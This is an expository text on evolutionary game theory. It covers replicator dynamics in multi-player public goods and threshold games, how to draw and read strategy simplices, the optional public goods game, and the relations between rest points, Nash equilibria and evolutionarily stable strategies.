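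In groups of G, payoffs are averages with weights such as x²(1 − x)², so they can contain powers up to G − 1. Payoffs are then curves instead of lines, and the curves can cross several times. Gokhale and Traulsen show that a game with groups of G and n strategies has at most (G − 1)^(n−1) isolated mixed rest points. With two strategies the bound is G − 1, and at most half of these rest points, rounded up, can be stable. With three strategies and groups of four the bound is 3² = 9, and they give a game that reaches it, in which two cubic curves cross nine times.

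Such games are rare. When Gokhale and Traulsen drew all the payoffs at random, about 24 per cent of the games with four players and three strategies had two or more mixed rest points, and the chance of reaching the maximum fell as they added players or strategies. For group games with two strategies, *On the distribution of the number of internal equilibria in random evolutionary games* (Duong, Tran and Han, 2018) gives a formula for the probability of each possible number of mixed rest points. But games that describe real situations do not have random payoffs, and their structure often limits the number of rest points much more than the general bound does.

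Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, offer a way to read off that structure without solving any equation. For each possible number k of other players who use A, write down the gain from using A instead of B, which is aₖ − bₖ. Then look at the signs of these gains from left to right, skipping zeros:

| game, with groups of five | gains for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | sign changes |
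|---|---|---|
| linear public goods game | −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | 0 |
| volunteer's dilemma | 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 1 |
| threshold game, three required | −0.2, −0.2, 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 | 2 |

The first sign shows whether A spreads when it is rare, and the last shows whether A persists when it is common. The number of mixed rest points equals the number of sign changes or is smaller by an even number, if a point where the payoff difference touches zero without crossing it counts as two. This is because the expected gain is a weighted average of the sequence, with the weight moving gradually from the left end to the right end as x goes from 0 to 1. The averaging can remove sign changes but cannot create new ones.

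The signs of the gains therefore determine the number of mixed rest points if they change at most once. If they change twice, there are either two mixed rest points or none, depending on whether the expected gain ever rises above zero. For example, if the cost in the threshold game is 0.4, the gains are −0.4, −0.4, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.4. These have the same signs as before, but the expected gain never rises above zero, so there is no mixed rest point.

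The method gives short proofs of results that used to take pages of algebra. It shows that the volunteer's dilemma has a single stable mixed state even if volunteers split the cost, so long as volunteering has a cost and a lone volunteer still gains from it. If each additional contributor adds more to the benefit than the last, the gains from contributing increase with the number of other contributors, so there is at most one mixed rest point, and it is unstable. For example, if each contribution in the linear game above is instead worth 30 per cent more than the one before it, contributors take over the population if they start above 45 per cent and die out if they start below. If each additional contributor adds less than the last, any mixed rest point is stable, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

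Benefits often rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. Such an S-shaped benefit gives at most two sign changes when the cost is the same for every contributor. Archetti and Scheuring use a formula for S-shaped benefits that approaches the linear game at one extreme and the threshold game at the other. They find that the mixed rest points barely move as the curve becomes less steep, until it is almost a straight line. A threshold game is therefore a fair approximation to many games with smooth benefits, but not to the linear game.

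Repetition can also turn a linear game into a threshold game. Suppose the players of the linear game above stay together for several rounds. Reciprocators contribute in the first round, and in later rounds they contribute only if at least three members did so in the round before. The other players never contribute. If exactly two of the others are reciprocators, a third keeps cooperation going and earns 0.8 in every later round instead of nothing. With fewer than two, cooperation stops after the first round, and with more than two, it continues whether or not the player reciprocates. With five rounds after the first, the gains from being a reciprocator are −0.4, −0.4, 3.6, −2.4 and −2.4 when zero to four of the others are reciprocators. The equations of Peña and colleagues then give an unstable rest point at 16 per cent reciprocators and a stable one at 61 per cent. If fewer than about two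 rounds are expected after the first, reciprocators always die out.

In Bruegger's games, additional rest points can arise even when players meet in pairs. If the entries of the payoff matrix change in proportion to x, the payoff difference contains x² and can cross zero twice. The dynamics of the shares alone therefore cannot show whether the additional rest points come from the make-up of the groups or of the whole population.

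### Collective risk and protection that needs a quorum

A group that falls short in the threshold game misses a benefit, whereas in a collective-risk game, if members do too little, the whole group may suffer a loss, as with floods or epidemics. *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate kind of contribution that makes such a loss less likely, for example to a network of epidemic surveillance stations that works only if enough countries take part.

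Players form random groups of five and use one of three strategies. Ordinary cooperators contribute 1 to a common pot, which grows by a factor of 2.3 before all five share it. Defectors contribute nothing. Protective cooperators contribute 1 to the pot and give up another 0.4 to protect the group. A group with d defectors suffers a collective failure with probability 1 − e^(−1.4d), which is 0 without defectors, 75 per cent with one and 94 per cent with two. A failure lowers every member's payoff by 4. If at least two members are protective cooperators, the protection switches on and reduces this probability by a fixed fraction, which Li and colleagues call the protection's effectiveness. The protection covers defectors too. With only one protective cooperator, the protection stays off and the 0.4 is lost.

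Uniform populations of ordinary cooperators and of defectors are stable. A lone defector among ordinary cooperators saves 0.54, the contribution of 1 minus the 0.46 it would have got back, but it also raises the group's risk from 0 to 75 per cent, an expected loss of 3.01. Among four defectors, a fifth raises the risk by only about 0.3 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.01, so defecting is better. If there are only ordinary cooperators and defectors, cooperators take over when they start above about 54 per cent of the population, and otherwise defectors do. A uniform population of protective cooperators is never stable, because protection is useless without defectors and ordinary cooperators save the 0.4 spent on it.

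What else can happen depends on how effective the protection is:

| effectiveness | rest points that appear | stable states |
|---|---|---|
| below 29% | | all defectors; all ordinary cooperators |
| 29% to 53% | two unstable ones with all three strategies | the same two |
| above 53% | also two with defectors and protective cooperators, one of them stable | the same two, and a mix of defectors and protective cooperators |

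When protection removes 29 per cent of the risk, the two new rest points change which starting states lead to which outcome, but they add no outcome. At 53 per cent, a third outcome appears, a mix of defectors and protective cooperators with no ordinary cooperators. Defectors make up 55 per cent of this mix when protection removes 70 per cent of the risk, and about half when it removes 90 per cent.

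The mix persists because protective cooperators are sometimes pivotal, as in the threshold game. A protective cooperator earns more than an ordinary one only when the other members include exactly one protective cooperator and at least one defector. At 90 per cent effectiveness, this happens in about a quarter of groups. In those groups, a protective cooperator avoids an expected loss of 0.88 per game at an extra cost of 0.4, so it earns 0.48 more than an ordinary cooperator. If protective cooperators became much more common, most groups would reach the quorum without an additional one, and the advantage would disappear.

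With these numbers, everyone in the mix earns about −0.6 on average, compared with −4.0 when all defect and 1.3 when all are ordinary cooperators.

A few protective cooperators cannot start the mix in a population of defectors, however effective the protection is. Each is almost always the only one in its group, so the protection stays off and the cooperator earns about 0.93 less than the defectors. At 90 per cent effectiveness, the payoff formulas of Li and colleagues give a threshold of about 8 per cent protective cooperators if everyone else defects. The population settles in the mix if it starts above this threshold and ends in universal defection if it starts below it. If effectiveness fell below 53 per cent for long enough, the population would slide into universal defection, and restoring the protection would not bring the mix back.

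A larger quorum makes the mix harder to sustain. For the mix to be stable, protection has to remove at least 66 per cent of the risk if it requires three members instead of two, and at least 83 per cent if it requires four. A higher running cost also raises this threshold. A larger loss has a less regular effect. When a failure costs 6 instead of 4, Li and colleagues find a stable mix if protection removes a share of the risk in a narrow band around 32 per cent, or more than 59 per cent, but not in between. These figures come from numerical searches around one set of values, so they show what is possible in the game, not what a typical population would do.

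The initial barrier also depends on random grouping. Li and colleagues point out that if protective cooperators cluster together, they may reach the quorum in some groups even when they are rare in the population.

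## How to draw and read a strategy simplex

Because the shares add up to 1, the last one follows from the others, so the set of possible population states has one dimension fewer than the number of strategies. With two strategies, the set is a line segment that runs from everyone using one strategy to everyone using the other. With three, it is a triangle, and with four, it is a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces. These shapes are called simplices, and the set of all population states is the strategy simplex. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) calls these shapes the natural coordinate system for the replicator equation. At each corner, everyone uses the same strategy. On an edge, only two strategies are present, and in the interior all of them are.

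A line is enough to draw the threshold game in which groups of five need three contributors. The rest points go at 0, 24, 76 and 100 per cent contributors, and the arrows run from 24 down to 0, from 24 up to 76 and from 100 down to 76.

### From three shares to a point on the page

Put strategy 1 at the bottom left, at (0, 0), strategy 2 at the bottom right, at (1, 0), and strategy 3 at the top, at (1/2, √3/2). All three sides then have length 1. The state (x₁, x₂, x₃) goes to the point

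(x₂ + x₃/2, √3 x₃/2).

A population's position in the triangle is the average of the three corners, weighted by the strategies' shares. A population split equally among the three strategies is at (0.5, 0.289), the centre. With four strategies, the same averaging works for the corners of a tetrahedron.

A strategy's share equals the point's distance from the side opposite that strategy's corner, divided by the triangle's height. If strategy 3 is at the top corner, a point halfway up the triangle means that half the population uses strategy 3. Along any straight line from a corner to the opposite side, the ratio of the other two strategies' shares stays the same.

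The replicator equation gives a rate of change for each share. The plotting formula only multiplies by constants and adds, so it also turns the three rates (v₁, v₂, v₃) into an arrow on the page, (v₂ + v₃/2, √3 v₃/2).

One can also plot two of the shares on horizontal and vertical axes, as Li and colleagues do for their game with protective cooperators. The states then fill a right-angled triangle, which contains the same information, but one side is longer than the others and one strategy has no axis. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) uses the equilateral triangle because it is more symmetrical.

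### A public goods game that players can stay out of

*Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) added a third strategy, the loner, to the linear public goods game. Cooperators join and contribute, defectors join and contribute nothing, and loners stay out and receive a small fixed payoff. The idea came from Rousseau's stag hunt, in which a hunter can always go off alone after a hare.

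In this example, three people are drawn at random from a large population. Loners get an income of 1, and the others play the game with each other. Each cooperator contributes 1, and the multiplier is 2.5. A cooperator or defector left without a partner cannot play and also gets 1. The population shares of cooperators, defectors and loners are x, y and z.

The number of participants affects whether people gain or lose from their own contributions. In a group of three, each contribution returns 2.5/3 = 0.83 to the person who made it, a loss of 0.17, while in a group of two it returns 1.25, a gain of 0.25. Loners therefore make contributing more attractive by making the groups smaller.

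### Drawing the triangle step by step

A strategy simplex can be drawn with a population of only cooperators at the bottom left corner, only defectors at the bottom right and only loners at the top. Every corner is a rest point because absent strategies never appear.

Next, treat each edge as a game with two strategies:

- Without loners, every group has three participants, so a cooperator earns 1/6 less than a defector at any share. The arrow points to defectors.
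- Without cooperators, a defector earns 1 if both of the others are loners, which has probability z², and 0 otherwise. Loners always earn 1, so the arrow points to loners.
- Without defectors, a cooperator earns 1.5 with at least one partner and 1 without. The arrow points from loners to cooperators.

None of the edges has a rest point between its corners. The arrows run round the triangle in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors.

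Behavior on the edges limits what can happen inside the simplex. For pairwise payoffs, Christopher Zeeman showed that knowing the rest points on the edges and in the interior, and their stability, leaves only a short list of possible pictures. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three strategies* (2015) uses this list to classify its cases, although in some of them three pictures still fit. Zeeman's list does not cover group games.

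The third step is to look for a rest point in the interior, where all three strategies must earn the same. Compare a cooperator with a defector who has the same two people drawn alongside. With probability 2z(1 − z), exactly one of the two is a loner, and the cooperator is ahead by 1/4. With probability (1 − z)², neither is, and the cooperator is behind by 1/6. The difference in expected payoff is

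f_C − f_D = 2z(1 − z)/4 − (1 − z)²/6 = (1 − z)(4z − 1)/6,

which is zero when a quarter of the population are loners. Cooperators do better than defectors if there are more loners than that and worse if there are fewer.

Participants must also earn as much as loners. A group that plays gains 1.5 for each contribution, so its members earn on average 1.5 times the fraction of cooperators among them. This equals the loners' payoff of 1 when two thirds of the participants cooperate. Participants make up three quarters of the population, so the rest point is at one half cooperators, one quarter defectors and one quarter loners. The plotting formula gives its coordinates as (0.375, 0.217).

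To check this directly, list everyone a participant might be drawn with at that state:

| the other two | probability | a cooperator earns | a defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| two loners | 1/16 | 1 | 1 |
| a loner and a cooperator | 4/16 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| a loner and a defector | 2/16 | 0.25 | 0 |
| two cooperators | 4/16 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| a cooperator and a defector | 4/16 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| two defectors | 1/16 | −0.17 | 0 |

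Weighting each payoff by its probability gives exactly 1 in both columns, the same as a loner's income.

The fourth step is to draw arrows at a grid of points. When each strategy makes up a third of the population, a cooperator expects 0.796, a defector 0.759 and a loner 1, and the average is 0.852. Multiplying each difference from the average by 1/3 gives rates of −0.019, −0.031 and 0.049. The formula converts these rates into the arrow (−0.006, 0.043), which points almost straight up, towards the loners' corner. Arrows elsewhere show that the population moves anticlockwise around the rest point.

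The arrows do not reveal whether the paths spiral inwards, spiral outwards or close up. That takes either a careful numerical solution or a proof, and Hauert and colleagues have a proof. Let p be the fraction of cooperators among the participants, x/(x + y). For the numbers used here, their argument shows that the quantity

p¹² (1 − p)⁶ z² (1 − z)³ / (1 + z)⁵

never changes along a path. It has a single peak, at the rest point, and falls to zero at the edges of the triangle. Each path therefore follows a contour line around the peak, like a walker who stays at one height on a hill, and returns to where it began. A population that starts at equal thirds goes round for ever, with loners rising to about 56 per cent and falling to about 7. Meanwhile, the fraction of cooperators among participants varies between about 49 and 81 per cent.

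Averaged over a full loop, each of the three strategies earns exactly 1. The option to stay out lets cooperation persist, but no strategy earns more than loners do in the long run.

The loops require a multiplier above 2. With a smaller multiplier, a contribution loses money even in a group of two, so cooperators always do worse than defectors. The interior rest point disappears, and every path inside the triangle starts and ends at the loner corner.

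The last step is to draw the boundaries between basins of attraction. A basin of attraction consists of all the starting states from which the population ends up at a given stable state. The optional public goods game has none, because no path settles anywhere. Franchetti and Sandholm (2012), in *An Introduction to Dynamo*, draw a boundary for a pairwise game that Zeeman devised:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
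|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 earns | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| strategy 2 earns | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| strategy 3 earns | −1 | 3 | 0 |

The population settles either at corner 1 or at equal thirds. On the edge between strategies 1 and 3, the outcome depends on the starting mix, with a rest point at 80 per cent strategy 1. Small moves away from this point along the edge grow, but a small share of strategy 2 shrinks, so exactly one path from the interior leads into it. That path starts at corner 2 and divides the triangle in two. Populations on the same side as corner 1 end up at that corner, and those on the other side end up at equal thirds. Franchetti and Sandholm found such paths by trying many starting points. It is usually easier to start just inside the triangle, next to the rest point, and follow the equation backwards in time.

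### Reading the finished picture

A filled circle usually marks a stable rest point and an open circle an unstable one. EGTTools' *Simplified 2-Simplex plot*, a guide to a Python package, follows this convention, as do Franchetti and Sandholm. In the optional public goods game, each corner is unstable because the next strategy in the cycle can invade it. The interior rest point fits neither category well, since a disturbed population neither returns to it nor moves far away.

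An edge can also consist entirely of rest points. If the multiplier in the optional game is 3 instead of 2.5, a contribution in a group of three returns exactly its own amount to the contributor, so cooperators and defectors do equally well without loners. Participants then earn twice the fraction of cooperators among them. Where more than half cooperate, participants earn more than loners, and loners die out if only a few are present. Hauert and colleagues therefore draw that half of the edge with filled circles and the other half, which loners can invade, with open circles.

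Programs that place the circles automatically can mislead. Franchetti and Sandholm's software marks a rest point as stable if, to a first approximation, no small disturbance grows. In the optional game, a small share x of cooperators among loners grows at a rate of about x², because cooperators seldom find a partner. To a first approximation, that rate is zero, so by this rule the loner corner would get a filled circle, even though cooperators take over from there.

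Background colour often shows speed, with red for fast and blue for slow. Arrows show direction, but many programs draw them all the same length.

It also helps to compare pictures. Each row of this table changes one number in the optional game and gives the new position of the interior rest point:

| | cooperators | defectors | loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| original numbers | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| groups of five | 23% | 11% | 66% |
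| multiplier of 2.8 | 51% | 41% | 8% |
| loners earn 1.2 | 60% | 15% | 25% |

Larger groups move the point straight towards the loner corner, so the ratio of cooperators to defectors does not change. A more productive public good mostly benefits defectors. A higher income for loners does not change the share of loners but replaces defectors with cooperators, because participants must earn more to match loners and only additional cooperators can raise participants' earnings.

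The result also depends on how groups form. A textbook chapter also called *Replicator Dynamics* uses the example of students who share coffee. Its formulas leave out random variation in group size, so a cooperator always earns exactly 1 less than a defector. The dynamics therefore have no interior rest point, and the ratio of cooperators to defectors keeps falling. The chapter's introduction describes cycles in which small clubs make cooperation attractive again, but these formulas cannot produce such cycles.

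### Software

EGTTools is a free Python package, actively maintained by Elias Fernández Domingos. As of December 2026, version 0.2.1 runs on Python 3.11 to 3.14. It draws triangles for very large and finite populations. Its one-step plotting function accepts only pairwise payoff matrices, but a separate function calculates the replicator equation for group games.

EvoLudo (2025) is a free simulation toolkit from Christoph Hauert, who co-invented the optional game. Version 2.0.0 came out in January 2025, and the project is listed as being in active development. Its interactive web demonstrations are an easy way to watch such games without writing code.

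Older programs remain useful, although they change little. Dynamo, described by Franchetti and Sandholm, handles three or four strategies and nonlinear payoffs, but it needs the commercial program Mathematica. Its project history (Sandholm, Dokumaci and Franchetti, 2012) ends in July 2013. *EvoDyn-3s* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2018) is simpler, mostly works with a free player and calculates rest points exactly. It accepts only pairwise games with three strategies, so it cannot draw the optional public goods game. *DeFinetti* (2020), another Mathematica program, is specifically for group games with three strategies. *EvolutionaryGames* (Gebele and Staudacher, 2022), an R package last released in August 2022, draws diagrams for two, three and four strategies.

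### What the picture hides

A path on the triangle shows which states a population passes through but not when. On the edge between loners and cooperators, cooperators take about 94 units of time to go from 1 to 10 per cent and only about 16 more to go from 10 to 90, although the second stretch is almost nine times as long. In the interior, a small loop around the rest point takes about 37 units of time, but a wide loop that passes close to the loner corner takes much longer. At a random moment, a population on the wide loop would probably consist almost entirely of loners, which the path alone doesn't show. Colours that indicate speed help, as do marks along the path at equal intervals of time.

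The smooth lines also leave out chance. With three strategies, a population of 100 has only 5,151 possible states, and chance moves it from one to another. *Agent-based models vs ODE models*, a chapter in an online textbook, explains that the equation is a good approximation for a large enough population over a limited period. Closed loops are especially sensitive to chance, because nothing pulls a population back to the loop it was on. *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2003) reports that in finite populations the paths spiral outwards until they hit an edge and one strategy disappears. The remaining two strategies then compete along that edge. For example, if defectors disappear first, cooperators usually take over.

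The drawing also depends on how strategies spread. If people who reconsider always switch to the current best strategy, the rest point of the optional game stays in the same place, but most paths spiral into it. Bousseyroux, Zérah and Benzaquen (2025) found in *Group-Level Imitation May Stabilize Cooperation* that the shares can also settle down when people copy only members of their own group.

A filled circle marks a state that is stable against the other strategies chosen for the diagram, but it doesn't show whether an omitted strategy could invade. On a line with only cooperators and defectors, universal defection gets a filled circle. Adding loners turns the line into a triangle, where the same state is a corner with an open circle.

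With four strategies, the simplex is a tetrahedron, which is hard to show on a flat page. One can unfold it and draw its faces as four triangles, but each face leaves out one strategy, so the drawing omits any rest point where all four are present and any path through the interior. Franchetti and Sandholm give an example with pairwise payoffs in which a path winds chaotically through the interior, never settling or repeating itself. Their software lets the user rotate the tetrahedron, which makes such a path much easier to follow, but it cannot colour the interior by speed, and the user generally has to choose the paths one at a time.

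Some games with four strategies can be drawn flat. *The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) studies a game in which players first decide whether to contribute and then whether to pay to punish those who did not. The four strategies are to contribute and punish (1), only punish (2), do neither (3) and only contribute (4). Contributing and punishing affect a player's payoff separately, so f₁ + f₃ = f₂ + f₄ in every state. By the rule for ratios, x₁x₃/(x₂x₄) then stays constant, so each path stays on one curved surface inside the tetrahedron. The paper flattens this surface into a square with a strategy at each corner. The square shows only one of infinitely many such surfaces.

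## Rest points, Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

The circles in a strategy simplex mark the population's rest points and show whether each is stable. One can also analyse the same game without the replicator equation by finding its Nash equilibria, the strategies that are best replies to themselves. The rest points and Nash equilibria overlap but are not identical.

At a rest point of the replicator equation, every strategy present earns the average payoff. A rest point is stable if, for any distance, however small, populations that start close enough to it always stay within that distance. It is attracting if every population that starts close enough converges to it, and asymptotically stable if it is both stable and attracting. The optional public goods game has a rest point that is stable but not attracting, because populations near it move around it in closed loops.

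The same list of numbers can describe a mixed strategy or a population state, so the definition of Nash equilibrium carries over to populations. State z is a Nash equilibrium if no strategy, present or absent, would earn more than the population average at z, that is, if fᵢ(z) ≤ f̄(z) for every i. The equilibrium is strict if z is the only best reply to itself. Only a pure strategy can be a strict equilibrium, because every pure strategy used in a mixed equilibrium earns as much against the mixture as the mixture does.

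### The folk theorem

Hofbauer and Sigmund list four links between the two notions, known together as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory:

1. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
2. Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
3. If a path that starts in the interior, with all strategies present, converges to a state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
4. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

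For the first claim, if no strategy earns more than the average, none of those present can earn less, or the average would be lower. They therefore all earn the average, and their shares stay constant. For the second claim, if everyone uses strategy i and it is the unique best reply to itself, it still earns more than every other strategy when a few people deviate, so the deviants' shares shrink.

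The third and fourth statements have the same proof. If a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, some strategy absent from it would earn more than the average there, and by continuity also in all nearby states. That strategy's share grows exponentially for as long as the population stays nearby, so the population can neither stay close to the rest point nor converge to it.

None of the four links works in reverse:

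| the converse that fails | counterexample |
|---|---|
| every rest point is a Nash equilibrium | a population of doves in the hawk–dove game, where a lone hawk would earn 2 and the doves earn 1 |
| every asymptotically stable state is a strict Nash equilibrium | equal shares of hawks and doves, where both earn 0.5 |
| every Nash equilibrium is the limit of an interior path | everyone uses B in the game below |
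| every Nash equilibrium is stable | everyone uses B in the game below |

The last two rows use a game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two players who both use A get 2 each; otherwise each gets 1. B is a best reply to itself, since a lone user of A also earns 1. But if a share x of the population uses A, its users earn 1 + x and the others earn 1, so dx/dt = x²(1 − x). Every mixed population therefore moves away from B, but very slowly while A is rare. A takes about 103 units of time to go from 1 to 50 per cent.

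The theorem also holds for group games. In the threshold game with three required contributors, the Nash equilibria are at 0, 24 and 76 per cent contributors. No population reaches the 24 per cent equilibrium unless it starts there. Universal contribution is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium.

Hofbauer and Sigmund also use the dynamics to prove Nash's theorem that every game of this kind has an equilibrium. They add a small inflow of every strategy to the replicator equation. The inflow pushes the population away from the edges of the simplex, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees a rest point in the interior. At that point, no strategy's payoff exceeds the average by more than a small amount. As the inflow shrinks to zero, so does this amount, and a limit of the rest points is a Nash equilibrium.

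### The two conditions for an ESS

Because a mixed equilibrium is never strict, the folk theorem does not settle whether it is stable. Maynard Smith and Price's evolutionarily stable strategy often does. Write π(p, q) for the expected payoff of strategy p against strategy q. A strategy σ is an ESS if two conditions hold for every other strategy μ, pure or mixed:

- π(σ, σ) ≥ π(μ, σ)
- if the two are equal, then π(σ, μ) > π(μ, μ).

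The first condition makes σ a Nash equilibrium. The second applies only when σ and μ earn the same payoff against σ. Suppose a small fraction ε of the population switches to μ. Almost all meetings are still with σ, so any difference in payoff against σ determines which strategy does better. If there is no difference, the payoffs from the rare meetings with μ determine it. At a strict equilibrium, every other strategy earns less against σ, so the second condition is never needed and σ is always an ESS.

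In the hawk–dove game, let σ be the strategy of playing hawk half the time. Every strategy earns 0.5 against σ, so the tie-breaker applies to every invader. Against a pure hawk, σ earns −0.5 and another hawk earns −1, while against a pure dove, σ earns 1.5 and another dove earns 1. In general, against an invader that plays hawk with probability m, σ earns 2(m − ½)² more than the invader earns against itself, so σ is an ESS.

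An ESS is guaranteed to resist only small invasions. In the stag hunt, both pure strategies are strict equilibria, but hare hunters resist stag hunters only while stag hunters make up less than 75 per cent of the population. This threshold is called an invasion barrier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a strategy is an ESS exactly when a single positive barrier works against all possible invaders.

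An ESS that uses every strategy has a much stronger property in pairwise games: it attracts every interior path. Since everything earns the same against such a σ, the tie-breaker applies to every alternative, including the one whose probabilities are the current population shares x. So π(σ, x) > π(x, x) in every state other than σ itself. Now follow the quantity

L = σ₁ ln x₁ + ... + σₙ ln xₙ,

which has a single peak, at x = σ. The logarithm of each share changes at the rate fᵢ − f̄, so

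dL/dt = σ₁(f₁ − f̄) + ... + σₙ(fₙ − f̄) = π(σ, x) − π(x, x) > 0.

L rises along every interior path, so the population moves towards σ. σ is the only ESS, because any other would attract some of these paths.

This last step fails for group games. In the threshold game, contributing with probability 0.76 is stable against small changes, but so is never contributing. In a pairwise game, σ's payoff advantage, π(σ, x) − π(x, x), is proportional to the square of the distance from σ in any given direction, so it has the same sign near σ and far from it. With group payoffs, the sign can change with distance.

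### Zeeman's game

The converse also fails here, because an interior state can be asymptotically stable without being an ESS. The standard example is the Zeeman game whose basins of attraction Franchetti and Sandholm drew. Strategy 1 earns 0, 6 and −4 against strategies 1, 2 and 3 respectively, strategy 2 earns −3, 0 and 5, and strategy 3 earns −1, 3 and 0.

At equal thirds, each strategy earns 2/3. Linearising the replicator equation there shows that a small disturbance spirals inwards and shrinks to about 1 per cent of its size in each turn, so the rest point is asymptotically stable. Strategy 1 is also the unique best reply to itself, since it earns 0 against itself while the others earn −3 and −1 against it. The state in which everyone plays strategy 1 is therefore stable as well and attracts some interior paths. An interior ESS would attract all of them, so the equal-thirds point is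 not an ESS.

The tie-breaker gives the same answer. Let σ be the strategy of choosing among the three strategies with equal probability. Against strategy 1, σ earns the average of 0, −3 and −1, which is −4/3, while strategy 1 earns 0. If a few people in a population using σ switched to strategy 1, they would earn more than the rest and take over.

So strategy 1 can invade a population of individuals who all mix, but not a population divided into equal thirds. Suppose that, in the divided population, strategy 1 rises to 40 per cent and the other two fall to 30 per cent each. Strategy 1 now earns 0.6, strategy 2 earns 0.3 and strategy 3 earns 0.5. Strategy 1 keeps growing at first, but strategy 2 shrinks fastest. Strategy 1 gets its payoff of 6 only from meeting strategy 2, so its advantage soon disappears. If the others all mix, strategy 2 cannot become rarer relative to strategy 3, so strategy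 1 keeps growing.

Hofbauer and Sigmund cite a theorem that a strategy is an ESS if and only if the population's average behaviour returns to it after a small disturbance, whatever mixed strategies its members carry, provided that some combination of those strategies can produce it. Asymptotic stability in the simplex covers only the case where everyone carries a pure strategy.

When a game has several stable states, the most profitable one need not have the largest basin of attraction. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts*, study players who each follow a fixed sequence of moves and start again from the beginning whenever their moves differ. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, and players who value later rounds almost as much as the present one, a stable cooperative sequence must begin with at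 least two rounds of mutual defection. After only one such round, a cheat who defects in every second round alternates between 1 and 5, for an average of 3, the same as under lasting cooperation. A longer opening phase of defection wastes more rounds, but Russell and colleagues find that such sequences have larger basins of attraction, so populations tend to end up with them.

### Rock–paper–scissors

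In rock–paper–scissors, if a tie is worth 0, a loss −1 and a win g, then for every positive g the only Nash equilibrium is to play each move with probability one third. How the population evolves, however, depends on g.

Since the candidate equilibrium gives all three strategies the same weight, it is enough to follow the product of the shares, which is 1/27 at equal thirds and 0 on the edges. The three payoffs add up to g − 1 in every state, and each meeting between different strategies yields g − 1 in total, so

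d/dt ln(x₁x₂x₃) = (g − 1)(1 − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁)).

The second bracket is zero at equal thirds and positive everywhere else. The product therefore rises if a win is worth more than a loss costs, stays constant if they balance and falls if a win is worth less:

| value of a win | product of the shares | length of one small turn | small disturbance after one turn | interior paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
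| 2 | rises | 7.3 units of time | 30% of its size | spiral in to equal thirds |
| 1 | stays constant | 10.9 | the same size | closed loops |
| 0.55 | falls | 14.0 | 2.9 times its size | spiral out to the boundary |

Equal thirds is an ESS only in the first row. In the third row, winning is worth so little compared with losing that people do best where ties are most common, near the corners. Zeeman proved more generally that, even when the three wins and three losses have different sizes, the interior rest point attracts every interior path exactly when the product of the gains exceeds the product of the losses.

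When a win is worth 1, the equilibrium describes only the population's average over time. Each strategy's share returns to its starting value after a full loop, so all three strategies must have the same average payoff over the loop. Because payoffs from pairwise meetings are linear in the shares, the three payoffs are also equal at the average state, which must therefore be equal thirds.

When a win is worth 0.55, even the running average does not settle. The population approaches the rock, paper and scissors corners in turn, coming closer each time. Near the rock corner, the share of paper grows at the rate 0.55 and the share of scissors shrinks at the rate 1, so scissors are much rarer when they begin to spread than paper was. Each stay near a corner therefore lasts about 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as long as the one before. In the long run, the stay that has just ended always accounts for about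 45 per cent of the time so far, so the running average keeps swinging. A real population would lose one of the three strategies along the way, and one of the remaining two would then take over.

The game still has exactly one Nash equilibrium. If a player expects the others to choose at random, every strategy earns the same, so the player has no reason either to leave the equilibrium or to stay at it. The equilibrium condition depends only on payoffs in that state, while the population's path depends on how payoffs change just outside it.

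### Three strategies, four strategies and more

With three strategies and pairwise payoffs, the dynamics get little more complicated than in rock–paper–scissors. Josef Hofbauer proved in 1981 that such games have no isolated closed loops. If one path closes up, so do its neighbours, as in the game where a win is worth 1. Populations that start from a range of points therefore cannot all settle into the same closed loop. Zeeman classified the possible phase portraits, meaning the patterns of rest points and paths. There are 33 that survive small changes in the payoffs, or 19 if a portrait and its reversal count as one. Including patterns that depend on exact coincidences between payoffs, there are 49.

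Games with four strategies allow much more varied behavior than games with three. Paths cannot cross, so in a triangle a path that winds around a point limits where it can go next, and it has to approach a rest point, a closed loop or the boundary. In a tetrahedron, paths can pass over and under one another. Hofbauer and Sigmund report games with four strategies in which populations settle into a cycle of fixed size, as well as simulations with chaotic attractors, where tiny differences in the starting state grow. They consider a complete classification out of reach.

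If no strategy's share falls below some fixed positive level in the long run, these games have exactly one interior rest point, and the time average of every interior path converges to it, even when the path is chaotic. If a pairwise game has no interior rest point, every path approaches the boundary.

Chen, Yi and Ma (2026), in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*, address one part of the problem for any number of strategies. They give a formula for the interior rest point and a test of whether it exists and is unique. They then examine the quantity from the ESS argument, the lead π(σ, x) − π(x, x), which depends on how far each share is from its value at the rest point. A symmetric matrix B, built from the payoffs, holds the coefficients:

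- If the lead is positive in every direction (B is positive definite), σ is an ESS and attracts every interior path.
- If it is never negative (B is positive semi-definite), the rest point is stable.
- If it is negative in every direction (B is negative definite), every other path goes to the boundary.

The three versions of rock–paper–scissors fall into these three classes in order. Economists already used an equivalent criterion for an interior ESS, but the explicit formulas make it easy to check.

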